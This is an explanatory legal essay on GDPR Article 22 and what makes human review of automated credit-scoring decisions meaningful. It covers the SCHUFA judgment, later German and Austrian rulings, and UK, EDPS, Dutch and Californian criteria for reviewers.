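# Meaningful human involvement when the AI judges better than its human reviewer

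## Why does the law want a human in the decision, and why is a better machine a problem for it?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's general law on personal data, restricts important decisions about people that software makes on its own, such as a scoring program's refusal of a loan. The legal term for these is "solely automated decisions". An organisation can keep its decisions out of that category by involving a person, but that person must play a real part in the decision, not just sign the form. Lawyers call this "meaningful human involvement".

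A customer applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's software uses her income, debts and payment history to calculate a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. This is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Her score falls below the bank's threshold, so the software recommends refusal. A loan officer then sees the application, the score and the recommendation, and can change the outcome. Under the GDPR, the customer is the data subject, the person whose data the bank uses to make a decision about her. The bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data and is legally responsible for the decision. The officer is the reviewer, and if he grants the loan against the recommendation, that is an override.

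### The four paragraphs of Article 22

The Article, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, begins with a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

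"Decision" is a broad term. In *Minding the machine*, an analysis of the rule's predecessor, the legal scholar Lee Bygrave (2000) argued that a process can count as a decision even if it is called a plan or advice, though it must bind its maker to some degree. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

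A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual position, as when an authority refuses a social benefit. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but lenders can hardly dispute that it covers the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, notes that recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives this as an example.

Whether the rule applies to the bank depends almost entirely on the word "solely". Read literally, the word would leave the rule with nothing to cover, since people write the programs and no decision is wholly a machine's. Bygrave proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated when no person actively exercises any real influence on its outcome, even if the paperwork ascribes it to somebody. In the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*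 (2017), the EU's data protection authorities jointly took the similar view that token involvement does not count.

The Working Party also read paragraph 1 as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right. This matters most to the customer who never complains. If she only had a right to object, the bank could refuse loans automatically until somebody exercised it, whereas a prohibition requires the bank to have a legal ground before it starts. Ireland's Data Protection Commission gives the public the same account in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*.

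Paragraph 2 contains three possible grounds. The decision may be necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the controller and the data subject. EU or national law may authorise it, if that law also lays down suitable safeguards. Or the data subject may have given explicit consent. A bank will normally rely on the contract or on consent, and a decision that is merely convenient for the contract does not count as necessary.

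A bank that relies on either of those must meet paragraph 3, which requires it to give the customer at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, the statute must provide the protection. Paragraph 4 adds a stricter rule for special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity. A solely automated decision may use these only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in either case.

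### One human before the decision, another after it

Human involvement matters at two points in this scheme, with different legal effects. Article 22 does not apply if a reviewer has real influence over the case before the decision is made. After a permitted automated decision, the data subject can demand human intervention, which means having a person look at the decision.

If the bank involves its loan officer in every decision, it needs none of the three grounds, so it does not have to show that automation is necessary for the contract or collect explicit consent. The special limits of paragraph 4 no longer apply, though the GDPR's general rules on sensitive data and its other duties still do. Article 22 also does not oblige the bank to offer a second human to a customer who dislikes the answer. However, the bank must pay for the officer's time on every file. And if the officer's involvement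 turns out not to be meaningful, the decision was solely automated all along, and the bank has probably prepared no ground and no procedure for contesting the result because it believed Article 22 did not apply.

The bank could instead let the software decide and keep its officers for complaints. This is faster, and officers spend time only on the files that customers dispute. But the bank must then rely on one of the grounds, and Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require it to disclose that it takes automated decisions and to give meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice made that duty more specific in February 2025. According to Rijo's summary of the ruling, a controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and if it claims a trade secret, it must put that claim before the competent authority or court. Three months later an Austrian court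 applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

If an officer handles every file, the customer gets a human without asking, but the officer may be hurried and the customer may never have the chance to explain herself. If human intervention is available only on request, she has to know of the right and use it, and by then the refusal already stands. Neither arrangement guarantees her a different answer. Bygrave observed that under the older European rule, a successful objection obliged the controller only to review critically the criteria behind the decision, not to change them.

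A bank that wants to avoid the restrictions has good reason to employ a reviewer, and equally good reason to make the review as quick and cheap as the law allows.

### From a French statute to the GDPR

The rule predates most of the technology it now governs. The French parliament adopted the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977) that December, and it became law in January 1978. Article 2 covered decisions that involve assessing human behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile of the person at all, while administrative authorities and private parties could use a profile as long as it was not their only basis. A bank could therefore use a profile if it added human judgement, but a court could not. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against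 them.

Bygrave counted less than a handful of countries, including Portugal and Spain, that had comparable provisions before the EU acted. The European Commission took up the idea when it drafted a common directive on data protection. Bygrave collects the Commission's explanations, which show what it feared.

In 1990 the worry was that people would lose the capacity to influence decisions about them if powerful institutions with extensive profiles of individuals decided solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow". Two years later the Commission added that officials and employees may give too much weight to the output of sophisticated software, which has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate their own responsibilities. Bygrave also read a concern for human dignity into these passages. He had argued earlier, with a co-author, that the interest in non-automated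 decisions goes beyond the possibility that machines make mistakes. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a current practitioner's guide, likewise describes the provision as protection against becoming the mere object of a machine's decision.

The Commission's 1992 explanation, which Bygrave quotes, specifically addresses lending. Under it, a bank may approve a loan based on an automatic assessment alone. After a negative score, the bank has to safeguard the applicant's interests, for example by delaying its final answer until it has carried out a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The loan officer in the running example has roughly the role the Commission described.

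The directive that came out of this in 1995 contained the rule as Article 15. It covered significant decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as creditworthiness. Bygrave illustrated the boundary with a bank. A machine that refuses to dispense cash because the account is empty evaluates nothing personal, but an automated refusal based on an analysis of the customer's payment history does. Member states could implement the rule as a ban, as Belgium did, or as a right to object, as Bygrave reports that Norway (which is outside the EU) did. The rule seems to have had little practical effect. Bygrave compared it to a house of cards because the whole right collapsed if a single condition was missing, and FIDIS, a European research network on identity, looked for court decisions on Article 15 and found none.

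The GDPR, adopted in 2016, kept the core of the rule and added to it. It allowed automated decisions based on explicit consent. For contracts, the directive had given only one example of a safeguard, letting people put their point of view. The GDPR made that compulsory, along with human intervention and the right to contest the decision. It also changed the description of the processing from evaluation of personal aspects to automated processing "including profiling". It is debatable whether this widened the rule, and Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, still describe the rule as a limit on decisions based on profiling. The debate doesn't affect the bank, because a credit score is profiling on any reading.

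The 2016 wording remains in force in the EU, but the Commission proposed changing it in November 2025. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, would turn the prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). An early compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appears to have dropped that change, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026, but talks on the final text must wait until the European Parliament settles its own, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports should happen in February. The United Kingdom used to share the EU rule, but since February 2026 its law has allowed most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

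### When the reviewer is the weaker judge

In 1992 the Commission warned that humans might give too much weight to a result that only appeared objective. The warning makes sense when an experienced officer is using crude software. But suppose the bank compares several years of predictions with what borrowers went on to do, and finds that its system is reliably better than its loan officers at telling who will repay. It is then no longer obvious how much weight an officer should give the system's result.

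The officer can examine the file carefully and still follow the recommendation to refuse. If he follows the recommendation on nearly every file, someone who sees only the list of outcomes cannot distinguish him from a colleague who confirms each recommendation without reading it. Only the colleague is a rubber stamp, meaning someone who approves without an examination that could have changed the outcome.

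The officer can also override the system, but this can make decisions less accurate. When the two agree, they are right or wrong together, so the system's higher accuracy must come entirely from the files on which they disagree. On those files, it is right more often than he is. Unless he can identify the cases in which he knows better, his overrides will usually add errors, either by approving loans to people who then default or by refusing people who would have repaid.

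The law requires a human with real influence over the outcome, and the most visible sign of that influence is a departure from the system's recommendation. If the human is less accurate than the system, most departures make the decision worse, and a reviewer who sensibly avoids them leaves little evidence that he was involved. This problem concerns accuracy, and only one of the historical reasons for the rule, the fear of misplaced trust in the machine, depends directly on accuracy. Better predictions do not resolve the complaint of a customer who wants someone to hear her before the bank decides, or who objects to judgement by machine as such.

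It also matters what the officer is short of, because a reviewer can fail in three separate ways.

The reviewer may lack authority. The bank's rules might let him confirm a refusal but not reverse it, or might require a manager's approval that never comes. Even if he judges the customer well, it will then make no difference. The bank can fix this by changing its rules and how it treats staff who use them.

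The reviewer may not understand the system. An officer who sees a number and a red light, but doesn't know which data went into the number or what the system leaves out, has little to examine. Bygrave argued as early as 2000 that because the directive entitled people to know the logic of automated decisions about them, the decision-makers themselves must be able to understand that logic, and the organisation must document it. Documentation and training can supply much of the missing understanding, though probably less as systems grow more complicated.

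Or he may lack better judgement, meaning that he is no more likely than the system to be right, either in general or on any group of files he could identify in advance. Changing the bank's rules will not give him better judgement. He may have full power to grant the loan and know precisely how the score weighs income against missed payments, and still be worse than the score at predicting who repays.

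An officer who understands nothing about the model can also judge a particular file better than the system does. He may notice, for example, that the missed payments on the file belong to another customer with the same name. Whether this helps the customer depends on the officer's authority to act on it. The text of Article 22 does not require the human to be as accurate as the machine, though regulators have since developed criteria for what a reviewer must be able to do.

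## What did the Court of Justice decide in SCHUFA, and what did it leave open?

In July 2018 a woman the judges call OQ applied to TeamBank, a German lender, for a loan of 5,000 euros. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, sent the bank a score of 85.96% for her. The bank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk" and refused the loan. SCHUFA held no negative payment entries on her, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. SCHUFA calculated her score with a scorecard used only for TeamBank's loan product, which attracts riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans do.

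OQ asked SCHUFA what data it had about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to say which factors it used and how it weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only informs its business partners, who make the decisions. If that was right, SCHUFA had made no decision about OQ and Article 22 did not apply to it. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA in June 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice in October 2021 whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision.

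When a national court refers a question in this way, it supplies the facts and the Court of Justice interprets EU law on that basis. One crucial fact was the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is insufficient. The court thought banks did so even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile, according to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, a review of the German case law.

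### How a score became a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that the score itself met all three conditions of Article 22 (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023).

In paragraphs 44 to 46, the Court concluded that the concept of a "decision" is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness as a probability. The GDPR does not define the word, but under recital 71 a decision "may include a measure".

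The Court established that the decision was "solely automated" in a single paragraph, paragraph 47, because SCHUFA's scoring is profiling and the question from Wiesbaden already described the calculation as automated. It could be this brief because it was examining the score, which a computer calculates, rather than the refusal. To decide whether the refusal was solely automated, it would have needed to know who at TeamBank handled OQ's file and what that person did with it.

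In paragraphs 48 to 50, the Court considered the lender's role when it examined whether the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect. The lender decides whether to grant the loan, but it "draws strongly" on the score, and a poor score almost always leads to refusal. The Court therefore held that the score affects the applicant at least significantly. Where a score "plays a determining role" in the granting of credit, calculating it is a decision in its own right.

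The Court thus treated the lender's reliance as evidence of how much the score affects people. It did not examine what the bank's staff did. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that a bank employee made the final decision, but the judgment contains no such finding. The Court did not find a human review inadequate or hold that a thorough one would make no difference. Nathan Genicot, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), found the order of the argument curious. As he reads it, the Court considered whether the score determines the outcome for the applicant when discussing the score's effects, but should have done so when discussing whether there was a decision.

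In paragraph 52 the Court called the rule a prohibition in principle, confirming the view that the data protection authorities took in 2017.

In paragraphs 61 to 64, the Court gives the practical reason for applying the rule to the score. If calculating the score were only preparation and the bank's answer were the only decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have taken no automated decision. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the bureau arrived at the number. The Court feared that companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work in this way, so it placed the duties on the company that has the information.

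As a result, SCHUFA may not produce scores on which lenders draw strongly unless one of the three exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Wiesbaden court had considered only one, authorisation by statute. It doubted that paragraph 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act was sufficient, because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether it was, but warned that without a valid legal basis SCHUFA would automatically be in breach of the prohibition. It also left open whether the bank's own refusal is a second automated decision.

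### Two readings of "draws strongly"

The judgment does not settle what happens if a loan officer at the bank reads every file properly before refusing. On one reading, the officer's review makes no difference if low scores nearly always lead to refusals, because that pattern shows that the lender draws strongly on the scores. On the other reading, a genuine review makes the score only one piece of evidence among others, so the refusal no longer follows directly from it.

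The outcome reading draws much of its support from the non-binding opinion that Advocate General Priit Pikamäe gave the Court in March 2023. He proposed that a score is a decision where the lender draws strongly on it "in accordance with consistent practice", in the words of the press release (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-634/21*, 2023). A practice is a pattern across many files, so a single careful refusal would not alter it. According to Heuking's *GDPR* (2023), a law firm's summary, Pikamäe accepted that the bank formally decides and may consider other factors, but he thought that the score predetermines the result. The Court did not repeat the phrase "consistent practice" in its ruling, though it relied on the similar finding about "almost all cases".

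Some practitioners read the judgment the same way. Mondaq's *CJEU decides on use of automatically generated scoring values* describes the test as whether the score in fact makes the person ineligible and the company relies on it to refuse her. Noguera recalls that companies used to believe a final human step would avoid Article 22, even if the reviewer relied heavily on the score, and concludes that this no longer works.

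The best argument for this reading is that an applicant with a low score will almost certainly be refused, whether or not the officer at the bank reads her file. Reuben Binns and Michael Veale had described the general problem in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article on multi-stage profiling, in which the result of one automated step feeds into later steps that may involve people. They pointed out that an early automated step can rule out outcomes before any human takes part, so a test applied only to the final step may miss the one that mattered. The outcome reading is also harder to evade, because a lender cannot free the bureau from its duties by adding a signature.

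The argument for the review reading is that "draws strongly" refers to the weight the lender gives the score, and how often lenders refuse applicants with low scores is only evidence of that weight. Low scores and refusals will also coincide when an officer independently finds that the applicants earn too little. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, infer that Article 22 does not cover a score if lenders give significant weight to other factors. They call the premise of the judgment questionable because, in their experience, credit bureaus' contracts typically require lenders to do this.

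The contracts are weak evidence, however. A clause that forbids a bank to rely solely on the score still allows the bank to rely on it strongly, and doesn't show how the bank handles files in practice. Boardman and Lölfing argue more convincingly that the Court reasoned from the facts it received. A national court that finds different facts at a different lender can reach a different result without contradicting the judgment.

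Genicot pointed out within a week of the ruling that the same score may therefore be a decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. This is awkward for the bureau, which has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data and so would need to know in advance how its customers will use the score. Genicot credits Binns and Veale with this point about timing. He suggests treating every credit score as a decision, and mentions American law, under which consumers can obtain their scores and the main factors that lowered them, however a lender uses the scores.

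For a credit bureau, the outcome reading fits the judgment better. The Court wanted to prevent a gap in protection, and that gap remains even if the bank's officer is conscientious, because he still cannot explain how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

The argument is weaker for the bank in the running example, which calculates its own score. The bank is the only controller and knows how the software works, so it could give the explanation that TeamBank could not. Boardman and Lölfing see room to distinguish cases where the gap does not arise. If the outcome reading applied here too, the bank's score would be an automated decision whenever the officer usually followed it, and even a careful review would not take the case out of Article 22. The Court did not say that it meant to go so far, but some commentators expect its reasoning to spread. According to *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das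 Scoring*, an analysis by the think tank cep, it may carry over to decisions that AI systems propose and people adopt. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* treats intermediate outputs as automated decisions if they materially shape what follows, even if there is a nominal review.

### What if the score is very accurate?

A lender has good reason to follow an accurate score. Suppose a bank earns 400 euros on a loan if the customer repays and loses 3,600 euros if she does not. It breaks even when the probability of repayment is 90%, since 0.9 × 400 and 0.1 × 3,600 both equal 360. Lending to a customer whose score correctly puts her chance of repaying at 80% would cost the bank 400 euros on average, so it refuses the loan.

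The officer may know something about the customer that the score leaves out. To justify a loan, this information has to raise the customer's odds of repaying from 4 to 1 (80%) to at least 9 to 1 (90%). It must therefore be at least 2.25 times as common among customers with the same score who repay as among those who default. A steady job might pass that test, but only if the score doesn't already include employment, because otherwise the officer would be counting it twice.

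As the bank includes more of the useful information in the score, fewer other facts remain that could reverse a refusal. Unless many applicants are close to the threshold, a bank that wants only to avoid losses will then refuse almost every applicant with a low score. The Wiesbaden judges found this pattern, which led the Court of Justice to treat the score as a decision. A more accurate score is therefore more likely to fall under Article 22, because lenders have more reason to rely on it.

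On the outcome reading, Article 22 applies more clearly to a better score, because lenders' refusals track it more closely. A lender that wanted to take the bureau's score outside the Article would have to depart from the score more often, which means granting loans it expects to lose money on. A crude score that lenders often ignore would fall outside Article 22, even though it may contain more mistakes.

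Article 22 has no exception for accurate decisions, and a more accurate score is more likely to fall under it because lenders rely on it more. This makes more sense if the purpose of Article 22 is to control the power that a calculation has over people's lives than if it is to protect them from inaccurate machines, since an accurate score that every bank follows has more of that power than a poor one. The Court described the purpose as protection against the particular risks of automated processing, and mentioned both error and discrimination. It also said that a statute authorising such decisions must require safeguards, including sound statistical methods and measures to minimise errors. A bureau that complies will probably produce better scores, and lenders will rely on them more.

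On the review reading, the score's accuracy should not matter in principle. An officer who reads the file, looks for facts that the score does not reflect and would act on them has reviewed the case, even if he finds such facts in only one file out of a hundred. But after reading the other ninety-nine files, he refuses those applicants because the score is low and he has good reason to trust it. In ordinary language, he draws strongly on the score. The review reading is consistent with the Court's words only if "draws strongly" means that the lender follows the score without a real possibility of departing from it, which the Court could have meant but did not say.

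The two readings therefore reach the same result as each other when a bank is careless, and also when it often disagrees with the score. They differ when an officer examines each file, nearly always agrees with the score and is right to do so.

### The test in the national courts

The Court of Justice returned to credit scoring in February 2025, but that ruling concerned the explanation a person can demand once a decision is automated. National courts, mostly in Germany, have had to work out what "draws strongly" means.

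OQ's case ended in Wiesbaden in late 2025, more than seven years after her application. TeamBank confirmed that it requests the special SCHUFA score for every application and that the score influences several stages of its process, but argued that the score was one factor among many, along with income and existing debts. According to PPC Land, the court held that the bank's reliance on the score was enough for Article 22 to apply, whether or not other factors also affected the outcome. It reasoned that a lender will necessarily give substantial weight to a scorecard it commissioned for one product because the standard score predicted too little there. This is close to the argument from accuracy, because the court inferred reliance from the effort put into making the score predictive.

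The court ordered Hesse's commissioner to take action against SCHUFA. According to IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), which summarises the court's press release, SCHUFA does not have to disclose its algorithm, but general information about scoring is not enough. SCHUFA must explain to OQ how it used her data to produce her score. PPC Land adds that SCHUFA must rank the factors by influence and explain how changes in her data would alter the result. The court gave permission to appeal.

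Other German courts had meanwhile disagreed about how a claimant can prove that a lender relied on the score, as PayTechLaw describes. The Leipzig Regional Court was the most generous to consumers, holding in May 2024 that an abstract risk of decisive influence is enough. In March 2025 the Bamberg Regional Court relied on the commercial use of the score and on letters from banks, and awarded 1,000 euros in damages. A month later the Bayreuth Regional Court (LG Bayreuth, 2025) presumed that the score shapes the decisions of companies that pay for it, unless SCHUFA can show otherwise. SCHUFA could not, and the claimant received 3,000 euros for several violations. IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that the Bremen Regional Court awarded 1,000 euros to a man who had been unable to rent a home or get insurance because of his score.

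In 2025, the higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg took a stricter approach. They noted that the Court of Justice had not established a general presumption, and they required specific evidence that the score had determined the individual decision. They also noted that German law requires lenders to consider factors such as income and assets. This gives the review reading some support, but only limited support. According to PayTechLaw, the statutes leave open to dispute how much weight these factors must have, particularly for very small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers. A legal duty to consider income also does not prove that a bank considered it in a particular case.

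The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on the question on 21 October 2026, in the cases of four people who had asked SCHUFA how it calculated their scores. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that they had already received tables of the scores SCHUFA had sent out in the previous twelve months, with the estimated probabilities of payment and the types of data used. The higher regional court in Dresden had largely agreed with the four. The federal judges partly overturned its judgments, and Dresden must now hear the cases again, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

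Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, summarises the test as whether a company's decision about the contract depends decisively on the score. A person has a right to the deeper explanation of the calculation only after suffering a concrete disadvantage, such as a refused loan. Under the ruling, if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows shortly afterwards, judges will presume that the score was the reason. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes this presumption because applicants cannot see into a bank's internal process, but objects that the ruling turns a right to information into a tool for limiting damage after the event. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, notes that SCHUFA need not disclose more for now, although consumers are in a better position to prove their case.

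Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also requires a concrete decision. On 11 June 2026, it rejected the view that a possible harmful effect is enough for the right to an explanation. The lower court had made no findings about any specific automated decision or its consequences for the person. Both courts thus avoid part of the timing problem, because a customer who asks after a refusal can point to a known use of the score. This does not make it easier for the bureau to meet its duty to inform people before it processes their data.

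The German presumption brings the law closer to the outcome reading, because it starts from a sequence of events rather than the quality of anyone's review. But if SCHUFA tries to rebut it, the lender's process matters again. The most convincing evidence would be a lender's record showing that it refused for another reason, such as the applicant's income being too low to cover the instalments. A record showing that an officer studied the file carefully, found nothing to contradict the score and refused would probably not be enough, because the score would still be the reason for the refusal.

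Germany has also added a provision on scoring, paragraph 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026. Its drafters wanted to give the calculation of scores a sound legal basis, after the Wiesbaden court had doubted the earlier one. If the new provision satisfies EU law, SCHUFA may continue to produce scores that count as automated decisions, provided that the safeguards are suitable. Under the 2023 judgment, these include at least human intervention by the controller, which for the score is SCHUFA. An applicant like OQ could then ask for a reviewer at SCHUFA, who would see the score and the stored data but normally not the bank loan officer's file.

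## What must a reviewer do for the involvement to count?

The Court of Justice did not examine how TeamBank's staff worked, so the SCHUFA ruling does not explain how a loan officer should review a file. Most instructions for reviewers come from regulators, whose guidance does not bind the courts. Court decisions offer little help, and *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes a complaint that precedents are scarce at the Court of Justice and in national courts.

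### The test in the European guidelines

The Article 29 Working Party revised its guidelines in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them. Under these guidelines, a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

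The controller should also use its data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. Because the assessment describes a procedure, it can show that bank officers look at every refusal before the letter goes out, but not what an officer did with one customer's file.

The Working Party gives two examples of online loan applications. In one, a human decides whether to grant the loan based on a computer-produced profile. In the other, an algorithm decides and the customer receives the answer automatically, without any prior and meaningful human assessment. Only the second decision is solely automated. The guidelines add that Article 22 does not apply when a system in effect makes a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes account of other factors in making the final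 decision.

The SCHUFA ruling has made the loan example less reliable, because the profile may now be a decision in its own right if the lender draws strongly on it. The example still shows what the authorities expected of the human, but they did not say how much weight the "other factors" must have or what "competence" means. It probably means ability, since "authority" already covers legal power. It is less clear what the reviewer must be able to do, since anyone with the right password can change a decision.

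### The British definition

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, added by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D lets a minister make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that specify when human involvement does or does not count. A minister could therefore settle the loan officer's case without waiting for a court.

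The same section of the Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer could override it but never considered doing so. Parliament used different words for banks and other ordinary controllers, which suggests that an opportunity to intervene is not enough for them.

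Article 22A also requires anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful to consider, among other things, how far the decision is "reached by means of profiling". The Act does not specify whether profiling counts for or against meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, treats profiling as a reason for caution because it is often complex and reviewers may find the result difficult to explain or challenge.

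As with the SCHUFA test, a more accurate score weakens the bank's case, because officers have more reason to rely on the score. But Parliament made profiling only one consideration and set no limit on it, so heavy reliance on a score counts against the bank but does not settle whether the human involvement was meaningful.

### The five criteria in the UK draft

The most detailed list of requirements is in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (automated decision-making), published as a draft on 31 March 2026. It gives five criteria but describes them as non-exhaustive, so a bank's review might still not count even if it meets all five.

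The reviewer should assess the decision at an appropriate point, "to ensure actual impact on the outcome". If the software has already sent the refusal when the officer opens the file, his review comes too late to have that impact.

The reviewer should be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. The ICO does not explain how these two criteria differ. One way to separate them is to treat the ability as practical and the authority as formal. A loan officer may have the bank's permission to grant a loan when the software gives him no way to do it, or the software may let him grant the loan when his manager forbids it.

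The reviewer should also have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The loan officer would have to know what a score of 80% means, roughly how the system produced it, and which customers the system is less reliable for, perhaps because the bank has lent to few people like them.

Finally, the reviewer should consider the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based. Looking at the score is not enough if he never looks at the income and payment history behind it.

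The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about a person, and it rejects ad hoc spot checks. If the bank decides 1,000 applications in a day and its officers examine 50 of them, the other 950 customers have received solely automated decisions, however thorough the officers are. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that the regulator had recently found many recruiters' human review to be superficial or uneven.

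The ICO words its rule on timing more strictly than its five criteria. Reviewers "should" meet the criteria, but the involvement "must" come before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while a reviewer can still change it. Designing the system does not count, because that happens long before anyone applies for a loan. Typing in the data does not count either. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers higher credit limits, and a human looks at a case only afterwards, if the customer challenges the result. The ICO finds no meaningful human involvement there.

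Organisations should also record how the human was involved in the decision. This goes further than the Working Party's impact assessment because the record is about the individual decision.

In one example in the draft, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement. The manager is surely no better than the clock at measuring when people arrive, but the clock does not determine whether the lateness deserves a warning. A person can thus contribute to a decision by answering a question that the machine does not answer. The loan officer has less room to do this, because if the bank wants only to avoid losses, the prediction of repayment settles most of his decision.

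The regulator had not published the final version by mid-November 2026. Its list of guidance in development, *Technology*, gave winter 2026 as the due date. In *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, the regulator still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator was by then the Information Commission, which took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the British government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

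The draft may eventually matter more than ordinary guidance. The ICO explains in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that the draft will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take that code into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). For now, the draft shows the regulator's view, and a court could disagree.

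### What other regulators add

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. This is more demanding than anything in the Working Party's guidelines or the UK draft, because it concerns results. However, the EDPS said it was not offering a legal interpretation.

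If a reviewer accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) regards the process as equivalent to an automated one. It recommends that where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume automation and treat the system as if it operated on its own. A reviewer should also have what the EDPS, following the researcher Sarah Sterz and her colleagues, calls "fitting intentions", meaning that he is trying to prevent harm and unfairness. An officer whose bonus depends on how many files he closes may have full authority and good training but still not be looking for mistakes.

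In May 2026 the EDPS turned many of its recommendations into a *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, a job description that explicitly allows overrides, and a record and analysis of every override. A bank could use it to find out whether its officers have the time and freedom that the legal criteria assume, although the EDPS did not design it as a formal test of compliance.

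The Dutch authority's final guidance, published in July 2025, has a four-part framework that requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The UK draft mentions only the data and factors "on which the decision was based". Read literally, it would allow the loan officer to check only the income and payment history that went into the score. A Dutch officer would also have to consider what the score left out, such as a letter explaining that the customer missed two payments while she was in hospital.

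This difference matters more as the system improves. An accurate system probably already uses its inputs better than the officer can, so an officer who reviews the same inputs will rarely find a good reason to disagree unless one of the inputs is wrong. His best chance of adding something is to use information the system never had.

California uses a similar requirement to limit the scope of its rules, whose duties on automated decisions apply from January 2027. The rules cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making, as Faegre Drinker (2025) explains. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes an exemption for decisions with "human involvement". For the involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output,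 analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

| | Article 29 Working Party | ICO draft | EDPS report and checklist | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | To change the decision | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | To override, without fear of reprisals | To make or change the decision |
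| Competence | "Competence to change the decision" | Understands logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Expertise in the field, training on known failures | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Information | All relevant data | Data and factors behind the decision | Reasons in plain language, confidence scores | The output and other relevant information |
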